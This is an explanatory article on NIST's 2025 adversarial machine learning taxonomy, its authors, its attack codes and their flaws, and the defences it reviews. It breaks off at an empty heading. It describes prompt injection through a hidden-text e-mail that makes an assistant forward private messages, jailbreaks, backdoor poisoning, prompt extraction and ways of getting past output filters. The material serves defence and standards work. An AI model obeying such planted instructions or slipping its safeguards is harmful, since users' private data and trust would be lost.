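# The 2025 edition of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy (AI 100-2e2025) and its lead author, Apostol Vassilev

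## What is the NIST taxonomy, and who wrote the 2025 edition?

*Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* is a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The report, numbered NIST AI 100-2, names and classifies the known ways of attacking AI systems and of defending them. NIST has published two final editions, the 2023 edition in January 2024 and the 2025 edition on 24 March 2025. Apostol Vassilev, a mathematician at NIST, is the first author of both.

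In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and the design of systems that can withstand them. Unlike a conventional program, which follows rules written by a programmer, a machine learning model learns its rules from examples, and even its makers can't easily read them. An attacker can therefore tamper with the examples, or search for unusual inputs on which the learned rules fail, without needing a bug in the code.

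Evasion means altering an input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead a car's vision system to mistake it for a speed limit sign, though any human driver would still stop. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself. Researchers showed this against spam filters as early as 2008. If a filter keeps learning from the mail it receives, a spammer can fill junk messages with words common in business letters, and after the next round of training the filter starts to throw out real business letters.

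Privacy attacks extract information from an AI system. Someone who can only query a hospital's diagnostic model may enter a patient's details and judge from the model's confidence whether that patient's record was in the training data. If it was, and the hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, the attacker has learned the patient's diagnosis. Prompt injection is specific to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which receive instructions and data as one stream of text. An attacker might send an e-mail containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and the recipient's AI assistant may follow it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because a third party planted the instruction. If the system's own user types in the attack, it is a direct prompting attack.

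Accidental failures, such as a model simply being inaccurate, fall outside adversarial machine learning, so Vassilev and colleagues leave them out. They also leave conventional break-ins, such as those into the servers that run a model, to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. But the 2025 edition does cover one fairly traditional security problem, supply chain attacks, in which a supplier slips malicious code into a model that others then download.

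### A common language without legal force

A shared vocabulary is useful partly because the literature is so large. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the draft of the 2023 edition, Oprea and Vassilev (2023) found more than 5,000 papers on the subject from 2021 and 2022 on the preprint server arXiv. By July 2024 the count since 2021 had passed 11,354. The people who need this work also come from different fields and use different terms. In ordinary cybersecurity, stealing a model's internal parameters is a breach of confidentiality, but machine learning researchers tend to class it as a privacy breach, along with leaking patients' records. Vassilev and colleagues follow the researchers' usage and note the discrepancy.

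Vassilev and his colleagues say they want to inform other standards and future practice guides by giving them a common language. AI 100-2 is therefore meant for people who write those documents, as well as people who build, test and govern AI systems. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and a footnote in both editions disclaims any legal standard, requirement or defence and any "force or effect of law". Vassilev and his colleagues also don't recommend how much risk an organisation or a society should accept, because they think the answer depends too heavily on the application.

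Other descriptions make the taxonomy sound weightier. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides for a forum that spring, Vassilev (2025) called AI 100-2 "a foundational standard" and said industry could build products, including ones for checking compliance, on the new edition's index, which gives each class of attack a code such as NISTAML.015. Digital Policy Alert, in *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats*, files the report under cybersecurity regulation, which is misleading if it suggests that the report imposes obligations. Vassilev's phrase is easier to defend, because although the taxonomy binds nobody by itself, it can gain force through other documents, and only through them, when a contract or later standard refers to an attack by NIST's code and so adopts NIST's definition.

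### From a 2019 draft to a 2026 draft

The project is older than the AI 100-2 number. In October 2019 NIST issued a draft report, NISTIR 8269, titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. It was already meant to provide a common language for future standards, and a team from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, reviewed it. In December 2020 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was still reviewing comments on the draft, and NIST never published a final version.

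Oprea and Vassilev's draft of 8 March 2023 superseded it. The draft had chapters on evasion, poisoning and privacy, but none on generative AI, which produces text or images. ChatGPT had been public for about three months, and the draft covered large language models in little more than a paragraph of its introduction. The comment period ran until 30 September. The final version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), divided the whole taxonomy into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI. NIST's editorial board approved it on 2 January 2024 and the agency published it two days later, but the report kept the draft's number, AI 100-2e2023.

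The board approved the 2025 edition on 20 March 2025, four days before publication. NIST's release notice said the agency had "finalized" guidelines first published in January 2024. The 2023 edition was not provisional, although that wording makes it sound so. According to the report's page on the NIST website, the agency uploaded a corrected PDF on 1 April 2025, with updated author affiliations and better text descriptions of the figures for readers who cannot see them. On 3 June, it noted an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, and left the correction to a future revision.

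NIST said in its announcement of 24 March 2025 that it planned to update the report every year, but it did not release a draft of the next version until 9 November 2026, more than nineteen months later. The draft, by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues (2026), has the old title and a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. Comments are due by 18 December 2026, so as of early December the 2025 edition is still the latest final version. NIST calls the AI 100-2 series "historical" in its announcement of the draft, which suggests that the old numbering has ended.

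The draft concentrates on agents, meaning software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses tools to act on its output and feeds the results back to it. According to NIST's November 2026 bulletin, the draft has a separate index for attacks on agents. The 2025 edition had only a short section on the subject. The draft also changes the label "AI" to "SI", for "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces this change to a campaign by President Trump to rename the technology. The draft's abstract is otherwise almost word for word the same as the 2025 edition's, and its keywords still begin with "artificial intelligence".

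### Apostol Vassilev and his co-authors

Vassilev is a research manager in NIST's Computer Security Division. He came to AI from cryptographic validation, which checks that encryption products implement approved algorithms correctly, and he has also worked on AI for autonomous vehicles. Both interests are relevant to the taxonomy, which uses misread road signs as a stock example and makes a comparison with cryptography in the introduction to each edition. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues concede that nobody has an equivalent proof for widely used machine learning algorithms. Vassilev developed this idea further in a 2026 paper that applies the reasoning of the logician Kurt Gödel to AI security. NIST (2026) presented the result in June as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

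Vassilev has also promoted the report publicly. In his slides, he asked his audience to send in new attacks and defences, as well as terminology that needed standardising. That fits the role of lead author, but the order of names is weak evidence of who wrote the most. The March 2023 draft listed Oprea before Vassilev, with a note that they had contributed equally and were listed alphabetically. The 2023 edition put Vassilev first and kept the note about equal contribution, but no longer mentioned alphabetical order.

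Alina Oprea, of Northeastern University, is the only other author who has worked on every version since that draft. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson joined for the 2023 edition from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco later bought. The 2025 edition added Maia Hamin from the US government's AI safety institute and Xander Davies from its British counterpart.

| Author | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Draft of November 2026 |
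|---|---|---|---|
| Apostol Vassilev | NIST | NIST | NIST |
| Alina Oprea | Northeastern University | Northeastern University | Northeastern University |
| Alie Fordyce | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | ElevenLabs |
| Hyrum Anderson | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | not an author |
| Xander Davies | not an author | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| Maia Hamin | not an author | US AI Safety Institute | NIST |

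Hamin's institute was another unit of NIST. Davies was the first person from a foreign government to co-author the taxonomy.

Both institutes have been renamed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, about five weeks before the new edition appeared. The PDF of 24 March evidently still contained some outdated names, since NIST corrected affiliations on 1 April, citing "institutional renaming" and corporate acquisitions. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the name beside Hamin's in the 2025 edition went out of use within three months. By October 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*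 (2026).

### How much of a collaboration was it?

In a Cisco blog post, Anderson and Fordyce called the revision a "transatlantic partnership" between Robust Intelligence, the UK institute and NIST, and said it would help regions align their approach to attacks on AI. NIST named both institutes, along with industry and academia, as partners in developing and maintaining the report. The UK institute lists the report by Vassilev and colleagues among the research of its Red Team, which attacks AI systems to test them. The listing gives the authors' names and the abstract but doesn't describe the institute's own part.

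The report itself offers firmer evidence. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and his coauthors thanked their "many NIST colleagues" for help with the text. In 2025 they thanked colleagues at both institutes, which implies that Davies was not the only person in London to work on it. Oprea and Vassilev had already thanked Germany's Federal Office for Information Security for comments in March 2023, though commenting on a draft is a smaller contribution than coauthoring the report.

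In a sentence in the introduction, both editions describe secure, robust and resilient operation as critical to trustworthy AI and refer the reader to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 edition also cited a taxonomy of AI trustworthiness there, which the 2025 edition replaces with the machine learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The new edition also cites AgentHarm, a benchmark Davies co-wrote that tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. Both citations are weak evidence of British influence, because the NCSC is separate from Davies's institute, its principles were public, and any competent survey of attacks on agents in early 2025 might have included AgentHarm.

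The 2025 edition is an American report, although one of its authors is a British government researcher. Only the US Commerce Department and NIST are listed as issuing bodies, and the disclaimers are NIST's.

Who wrote which part is unknown. All six authors say they "contributed equally to this work", the same wording used in the earlier edition. Hamin and Davies may well have written the new pages on agents and on the misuse of models, because they joined when those pages were added and their institutes tested advanced models for dangers of that sort. But the other four also had fifteen months of new research to absorb, so they could also have written those pages.

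## How does the 2025 edition classify attacks, and does the scheme work?

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They used the same five in the 2023 edition and added the index of NISTAML codes in 2025. The dimensions work well for describing a single attack, but the codes work less well, mainly because they combine several dimensions in one list.

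### The five dimensions

The type of system is either predictive or generative, and the stage is either training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion, prompt injection and most privacy attacks happen once the model is in use. Generative models are often trained in two steps. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, and in fine-tuning, developers adapt it to a task. Different organisations often carry out the two steps, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may inherit an attack made during pre-training.

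The scheme defines an attacker's goal by the property of the system the attacker wants to violate. In an availability breakdown, other users can't get timely and reliable service. Energy-latency attacks cause this with inputs that make a model use far more time and power than usual. In an integrity violation, the system works against its purpose and produces what the attacker wants, as when a car misreads a stop sign. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data, the model, or documents the model can read. For generative AI, the scheme adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions the system's owner built into it.

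Capabilities are what the attacker can control or access. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six: control of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, and the inputs it receives after deployment; query access (submitting inputs to the model and seeing its outputs); and "label limit". Label limit is really a restriction, since it means the attacker can't choose the labels on the training examples.

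Backdoor poisoning shows why these distinctions are useful. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The model learned to associate the patch with that class and then misclassified any image containing the patch. A backdoor attacker needs to control both the training data and the later inputs, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires both. A "clean-label" backdoor is harder to plant because the attacker can't change the labels, but it is more realistic. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software assigns the label.

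The shorter list for generative AI consists of training data control, model control, query access and resource control. An attacker with resource control can alter material that the model reads while running, such as a web page. Model control replaces source code control, which was on the 2023 list for generative AI.

Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. This very strong assumption is mainly used to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as everyone else. Grey-box attacks cover the cases between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can still use white-box methods by training a substitute model, working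 out an attack on it, and then trying that attack on the real target.

### The index and its codes

NIST said in its announcement that the index would allow "fine-grain definition and navigation of attacks" and help practitioners communicate consistently. The index has 23 classes of attack under five headings. Each code begins with NISTAML. The first two digits after the point give the heading, such as .03 for privacy compromises, and a third digit gives the class. For example, membership inference, the attack on the hospital's diagnostic model described earlier, is NISTAML.033.

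| Heading | Attacks on predictive AI | Attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011, clean-label poisoning .012, data poisoning .013, energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018 |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012, clean-label backdoor .021, evasion .022, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, black-box evasion .025, model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, misaligned outputs .027 |
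| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031, reconstruction .032, membership inference .033, property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, membership inference .033, prompt extraction .035, leaking information from user interactions .036, training data attacks .037, data extraction .038, compromising connected resources .039 |
| Misuse (.04) | none | Prompt injection .018 |
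| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

Readers can't tell an attack's goal from its code, even though the numbering looks hierarchical. Indirect prompt injection is .015, which begins with the digits for availability, but it also appears under integrity and privacy. Prompt injection, .018, appears under four headings. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably explain that some classes appear several times in their diagram of generative attacks because one technique can serve different goals.

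The scheme also classifies attacks along other dimensions. It separates black-box evasion from other evasion only by what the attacker knows, and clean-label poisoning from other poisoning only by what the attacker can control. Supply chain attacks have a heading beside the four goals, although a supply chain is a route into a system rather than a goal, and Vassilev and colleagues never list it as one in the text.

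### One e-mail, several codes

The earlier example, an e-mail with a hidden instruction to forward messages to a stranger, is an attack on a generative system at deployment. The attacker's goal is a privacy compromise. Their capability is resource control, since they can't log in to the assistant but can place text that it will read. The attack is black-box because the attacker only needs to guess that the recipient has an assistant that can read and send mail.

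The attack has a clear classification on all five dimensions, and the classification is useful to a defender. For instance, limiting the number of queries per user would be pointless here because the attacker sends none.

The index is less tidy, because three of its entries fit this attack. The technique is indirect prompt injection (.015). "Compromising connected resources" (.039) also applies, and Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with almost exactly this case, a model in an e-mail program that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. The third entry is "misaligned outputs" (.027), which covers hijacking an agent so that it carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or in addition to it. The .027 passage also covers worms, and the attack would become one if the hidden text also told the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the user's address book.

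The text reserves .018 for attacks by the system's own user. Someone working from the index alone might mistakenly add it, because the index labels it "prompt injection" and the glossary defines indirect prompt injection as a type of prompt injection.

Two security teams could therefore record the same incident under different codes while both following NIST. Teams could sensibly use .015 for how the attack got in and .039 for what it did, but Vassilev and colleagues give no rule for choosing. They also provide no code for the assistant being an agent, which is what allowed it to send anything.

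### What the new terms change

The largest wording change concerns misuse. In the 2023 edition, an abuse violation occurred when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". The examples were mostly harms, such as hate speech, media inciting violence, and text or code that enables a cyberattack. The 2025 edition uses the term "misuse enablement", which depends on whether the attacker deliberately got around a technical restriction.

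Suppose a fraudster asks a model with no restrictions to write a phishing e-mail, and it does. Under the 2023 definition this is an abuse violation, or close to one, because the fraudster has used a general writing tool for crime. Under the 2025 definition it isn't an attack on the AI system, because there was no safeguard to defeat. It would count as an attack if the fraudster had needed a role-playing trick to get the same e-mail from a model trained to refuse, even though the victim would lose the same money. The 2025 definition also counts it as misuse enablement when a novelist tricks a model into writing a harmless scene that the model's owner has blocked.

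Vassilev and colleagues justify the new test by arguing that the techniques for defeating safeguards are often the same whatever the misuse, so a taxonomy can cover them without listing every harm. This is probably the better test for a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because a developer can check whether a safeguard held, but the harm depends on what the user does with the text afterwards. However, anyone who used category .04 to count harmful uses of AI would miss every case involving a model without safeguards.

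The change also removed some duplication. In 2023, abuse included attacks on the user by a third party, such as making a chatbot recommend a fraudulent website, and Vassilev and colleagues listed wrong summaries of documents under both integrity and abuse. They now treat both kinds of attack as integrity violations. The 2025 edition still includes the word "abuse" in its keywords, and its index has "misuse violations" where the text has "misuse enablement".

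In 2023, "direct prompt injection" meant any text that a user entered to alter a language model's behaviour. The 2025 edition uses the broader term "direct prompting attack" and limits "direct prompt injection" to cases where the user's text is combined with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application's designer gives the model). Jailbreaking a model that has no system prompt is therefore a direct prompting attack but not an injection. The narrower definition is an improvement because "injection" implies that the text is being inserted into something else.

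AI 100-2e2025 doesn't use its terms consistently, though. The pages on defences go back to "direct prompt injection" for all direct prompting attacks. The report also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, although its glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack.

The 2025 edition renamed "gradient-based attacks" on language models "optimization-based attacks". A gradient shows how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and calculating it normally requires access to the model's internals, which is why Vassilev and colleagues described these attacks as white-box in 2023. The new term also covers methods that need no gradient from the target, such as random search or testing candidate prompts on a stand-in model. People who can only query a system can use these methods to automate attacks, so the old name had become too narrow.

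The note on why the authors prefer "privacy" to "confidentiality", described earlier, is also new. The 2023 edition introduced the three traditional security goals as availability, integrity and confidentiality, but then used "privacy compromise" for the third. The 2025 edition uses "data confidentiality" only for protecting data from unauthorised access. Developers can use cryptography to keep data confidential throughout training, but the finished model may still reveal some of it in its answers.

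The revised definition of availability is less successful. The 2023 edition defined an availability attack as an indiscriminate attempt to break down a model's performance. The 2025 edition defines it as disruption of other users' timely and reliable access, which fits a chatbot that hangs better than a poisoned spam filter that still classifies messages promptly but gets them wrong. Vassilev and colleagues still put such poisoning under availability, reasoning that a filter can become bad enough to be useless.

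### The criticism from Japan

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) contains the most detailed criticism of the scheme and appeared about three months after the new edition. The three work at Japan's AI Safety Institute and its parent body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and write for security practitioners who aren't AI specialists. They rely heavily on the NIST report and say the index has made it easier to navigate. But they find the taxonomy complex and repetitive, because the same methods appear under several goals.

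Their first example is that .015, indirect prompt injection, and .027, misaligned outputs, describe "identical attacks from different objectives". This is slightly overstated. In the NIST text, .027 marks the integrity attacks within the chapter on indirect prompt injection, so it is part of .015, which also covers attacks on privacy and availability. But the index lists the two side by side under integrity, as if they were separate, which would reasonably confuse a practitioner.

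Kiribuchi and colleagues are right that model poisoning has three codes (.011, .026 and .051), but the inconsistency is a bigger problem than the number of codes. Model poisoning gets a new code when the attacker's goal changes from availability to integrity, but data poisoning keeps .013 for both, with no apparent principle behind the difference.

They also point out two omissions, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. Code injection here includes hiding a harmful program in a model file, so that it runs when someone loads the model. Vassilev and colleagues had a section on unsafe model files in 2023 but later dropped it. They now cover only supply chain attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so leaving out code injection looks like a decision about scope. Readers may still regret the omission, since anyone who downloads a model is exposed to both kinds of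 attack.

The criticism is only half right about fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues do discuss "fine-tuning circumvention", in which an attacker retrains a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This attack has a glossary entry and appears in the diagram of generative attacks, but it has no code in the index. The index lists only prompt injection under misuse, even though the text also describes poisoning training data to plant a universal jailbreak in a model.

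Comparing the index with the text reveals further faults. Two codes, .016 for availability attacks by indirect prompt injection and .017 for time-consuming background tasks, appear in the text but not in the index. The index lists "Training data attacks" (.037) under privacy, but the passage with that code is about poisoning. Stealing a system prompt appears under both .035 and .038. The index lists model extraction only for predictive AI, although the chapter on generative AI also discusses it.

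In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error on page x but didn't describe it, and referred readers to a separate list of potential updates. The error could plausibly be the missing .016 and .017, because availability attacks on generative AI are on that page. But the entire predictive half of the index is also on that page, and the error could be there.

### Sorting by goal or by technique

Kiribuchi and colleagues propose eleven types of attack, sorted by technique, and record the effects of each separately under the traditional headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sorting by technique helps investigators, who can often see how an attacker got in before they know what the attacker wanted. It also suits defences, which tend to block a technique whatever the attacker's goal. For example, if an assistant could reliably ignore instructions in the mail it reads, those instructions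 could not make it forward private messages or give false summaries.

One argument for sorting attacks by goal is that it shows a system's owner what could be lost. A hospital may tolerate an hour without its diagnostic model but not the exposure of its patients' records. Goals also change more slowly than techniques, so a new way of stealing training data needs no new heading, and managers who have never heard of it will understand why it matters.

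A short list of techniques can also hide important differences. In the Japanese scheme the forwarded e-mail has one label, prompt injection, which is simpler than three codes. But the same label could apply when a user coaxes a chatbot into revealing its instructions. The attacker is a stranger in the e-mail case and the user in the chatbot case, and the victims differ too. Vassilev and colleagues classify the two attacks separately.

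The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the NIST chapters are also organised mostly by technique. Evasion, poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection each have their own chapter and defences, and only the diagrams and the index begin with goals. Kiribuchi and colleagues need a second list for effects. Both teams have found that an attack needs at least two labels, one for the method and one for the result. The weakness of the NISTAML codes is that some stand for the method, some for the result and some for a mixture of both.

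MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, already separates attackers' goals ("tactics") from their means ("techniques").

### Who has used the scheme

The Japanese paper is also the clearest case of anyone using the codes. Kiribuchi and colleagues include a table matching their eleven types to 22 of the 23 NIST classes in the index, leaving out only .037, the privacy code that leads to a passage on poisoning. Six codes, including all three from the e-mail example, correspond to their single category of prompt injection. The NIST scheme isn't always the more detailed, though, since its one code for reconstruction, .032, covers three of their subtypes.

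Other uptake is more limited. On 6 May 2026, a national contact point added the report to the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a repository of policy initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The listing makes the report easier to find but is not evidence that any government classifies attacks with it. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) include the taxonomy in a list of the agency's own cybersecurity work on AI, but the list does not use the taxonomy's codes.

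Vassilev and colleagues, in turn, borrow cases from ATLAS, such as one in which attackers caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting altered samples of it. ATLAS has its own numbering, in which prompt injection is AML.T0051. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has another list for applications built on language models. NIST's codes therefore compete with schemes that many security teams already know.

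NISTAML codes may be most useful in NIST's own guidance. The agency has drafted a Cyber AI Profile and, according to the National Law Review, is developing "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to go with it. The overlays will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST will have to specify which attacks each control is meant to stop, and the codes would be an obvious way to do that, provided that it first settles which code belongs to which attack.

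## Can the attacks be stopped, according to the report and to Vassilev?

Vassilev and colleagues think that nobody can yet stop all the attacks. Most defences, which NIST calls mitigations, are empirical, meaning that researchers have tested them against known attacks but can't prove that they will hold against new ones. They therefore advise designers to assume that a model exposed to attackers can and will produce malicious output, and to limit the damage that output can do. Vassilev has since argued that no finite set of guardrails can ever be complete. The report's advice is sound, but his proof supports it less well than he suggests.

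### Defences for predictive models

Researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion that worked against weak attacks, and others soon broke them with stronger ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. They want anyone who proposes a new defence to try to break it with adaptive attacks.

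Three defences have held up better. In adversarial training, developers generate altered inputs while the model is learning and add them to the training data with the correct labels. This is slow and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer, which proves that no alteration below a certain size can change that answer. The proof covers only some inputs, and accuracy again tends to fall. Formal verification checks a network's output mathematically, but it requires a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some of the operations they use.

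Poisoning that ruins a whole model is usually easy to notice because it lowers the model's standard performance scores. Developers can also remove training examples that look unusual or that make the model less accurate. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger, such as the same patch in every picture, so they work less well against triggers that vary between inputs.

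### Defences for generative models

During training, developers can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or to trust the system prompt more than text from elsewhere. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, although the model may then be worse at recognising harmful content. They can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called "unlearning", but attackers have extracted supposedly unlearned data. Despite these measures, Vassilev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current models remained "highly vulnerable" to direct prompting attacks.

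Evaluation measures how easily attacks on a model succeed, so that its owner can decide how much to trust it. Testers may miss a weakness that someone with more time, money or luck would find. Their results also go out of date when someone invents a new attack or the model gains new abilities, so the report recommends testing after release as well.

Once the model is in use, its operator has more options:

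| Defence during deployment | Weakness or cost |
|---|---|
| Marking off the user's text from the operator's instructions | The model may still follow the user's text |
| Using another model to detect harmful inputs or outputs | Attackers can fool the detector too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the main model |
| Rewording the input before the model reads it | Can be expensive or make the answers worse |
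| Running several altered copies of a prompt and combining the answers | Multiplies the number of queries and may reduce quality |
| Limiting queries or the settings users can change | Gets in the way of legitimate uses |
| Logging activity and banning attackers | Often works only after an attempt |
| Watermarking outputs so that others can trace them | No watermark is robust in all circumstances |

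Changing the system around the model is more promising, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model handle untrusted material only through a well-defined interface. In the earlier example of an e-mail with hidden instructions, one model could read incoming mail without being able to send any, and pass on only the sender, the date and a proposed meeting time. The hidden text might still produce a false meeting time, but it couldn't make that model forward private messages. Restrictions like these also make the assistant less capable.

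### Differential privacy has a guarantee

Differential privacy is an exception to the general lack of proofs. It adds carefully measured randomness to a computation so that the result depends very little on any one person's record. Under the original definition, if two datasets differ in a single record, the probability of any particular result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more privacy.

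This directly limits membership inference, the attack on the hospital's diagnostic model described earlier, and also protects against reconstruction of the training data. It can reduce targeted poisoning too, since no single record has much influence. But the guarantee covers only the records in the training data, so it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model. Vassilev and colleagues also report negative results against property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. It also wouldn't protect the e-mails that an assistant reads while running.

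The strength of the guarantee also depends on ε. When ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by only about 11 per cent. The 2020 US Census release used 19.61, which under the original definition would allow them to differ by a factor of about 330 million. The real leakage is probably smaller, perhaps much smaller, because the formula describes the worst case. Vassilev and his colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the leakage, for example by planting recognisable artificial records in the training data and checking whether they show up in the model's output.

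### Three theoretical limits

Vassilev and colleagues cite several mathematical results to explain why better defences have been so hard to find. They summarise each result in about a sentence and leave out important conditions.

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting and rejecting altered inputs is hardly any easier than labeling them correctly. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every image altered by up to some distance from the original. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that correctly labels images altered by up to half that distance. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches nearby for one that the detector accepts, and uses its label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within range, and the label is correct because every image in the search area is close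 enough to the original that the detector won't mislabel it.

The search could take an impractical amount of computing, so the method is useful for checking whether a claim is plausible but not for building a classifier. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. He showed that detection is hard but did not prove it impossible. The NIST authors call the two problems equivalent without mentioning the halved distance or the computing required.

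Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered filters that judge a language model's output by its meaning. If the model can encode its answer so that only the user can decode it, a harmless-looking text may contain a harmful one. The filter can't tell whether it does, so it must allow everything or block everything. This argument assumes that the model can encode reliably and that the filter doesn't know the code. For filters on inputs, Glukhov and colleagues rely instead on an older theorem that no algorithm can decide in general what a program will do. They concede that this theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited.

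Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can request several harmless pieces separately and assemble them into something harmful, which no filter on single answers would catch. One exception is a system restricted to a list of approved inputs or outputs, which can be safe but loses most of what makes a language model useful. They still recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and monitoring of users, and note that computer security often has to deal with "unsolvable" problems.

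The broadest claim comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which has a small weight, α. The more a prompt resembles text that the bad part would produce, the more weight that part gets in the model's continuation.

This can happen quickly. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds are initially a million to one against the bad part, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by ten, so the odds are even after six sentences and a thousand to one in its favour after nine. If better training had made the initial odds a billion to one against the bad part, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

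Under the theorem, a prompt of (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β sentences is enough, where ε is how close the model must come to the bad part's behaviour and β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. The theorem requires that the parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets, that the bad part behaves badly after any prompt, and that the attacker can enter a long enough prompt. Vassilev and colleagues omit these conditions when they write that a suitable prompt exists as long as a model has "any probability" of the behaviour.

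Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from Meta. They couldn't separate its real good and bad parts, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used text from the copy as prompts. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also saw signs of a side effect, which they left as a conjecture: safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would undo some of the protection. The experiment supports the theory for one fairly small model from 2023, without outside filters.

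### The trade-off with accuracy

Even a defence that works may have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of accuracy against robustness to attacks. A system is "Pareto inefficient" if another available system is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining systems form the Pareto front.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that model A labels 95 per cent of ordinary road signs correctly and 40 per cent of altered ones. Model B gets 90 and 60 per cent, and model C gets 88 and 50. Nobody should choose C, because B is more accurate on both kinds of sign. The choice between A and B depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm a mistake would do, and mathematics can't settle it. A company that sorts holiday photographs might reasonably choose A, while a carmaker might reject both.

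The graph is hypothetical, and real comparisons are harder because fairness, privacy and ease of explanation matter too. Researchers also test defences under different assumptions, so their results are often not comparable. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to measure all these properties together for each new defence, though they admit this makes testing more expensive.

In their discussion of risk management, the authors conclude that adversarial testing before release is still useful despite the theoretical limits. Testing can close off many routes, making attacks harder than most attackers are willing or able to manage. But organisations that build models with dangerous capabilities, or that rely on models where mistakes have serious consequences, may need measures beyond testing. The authors don't say which measures would be enough, in keeping with their decision not to recommend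 a level of acceptable risk.

### Vassilev's proof

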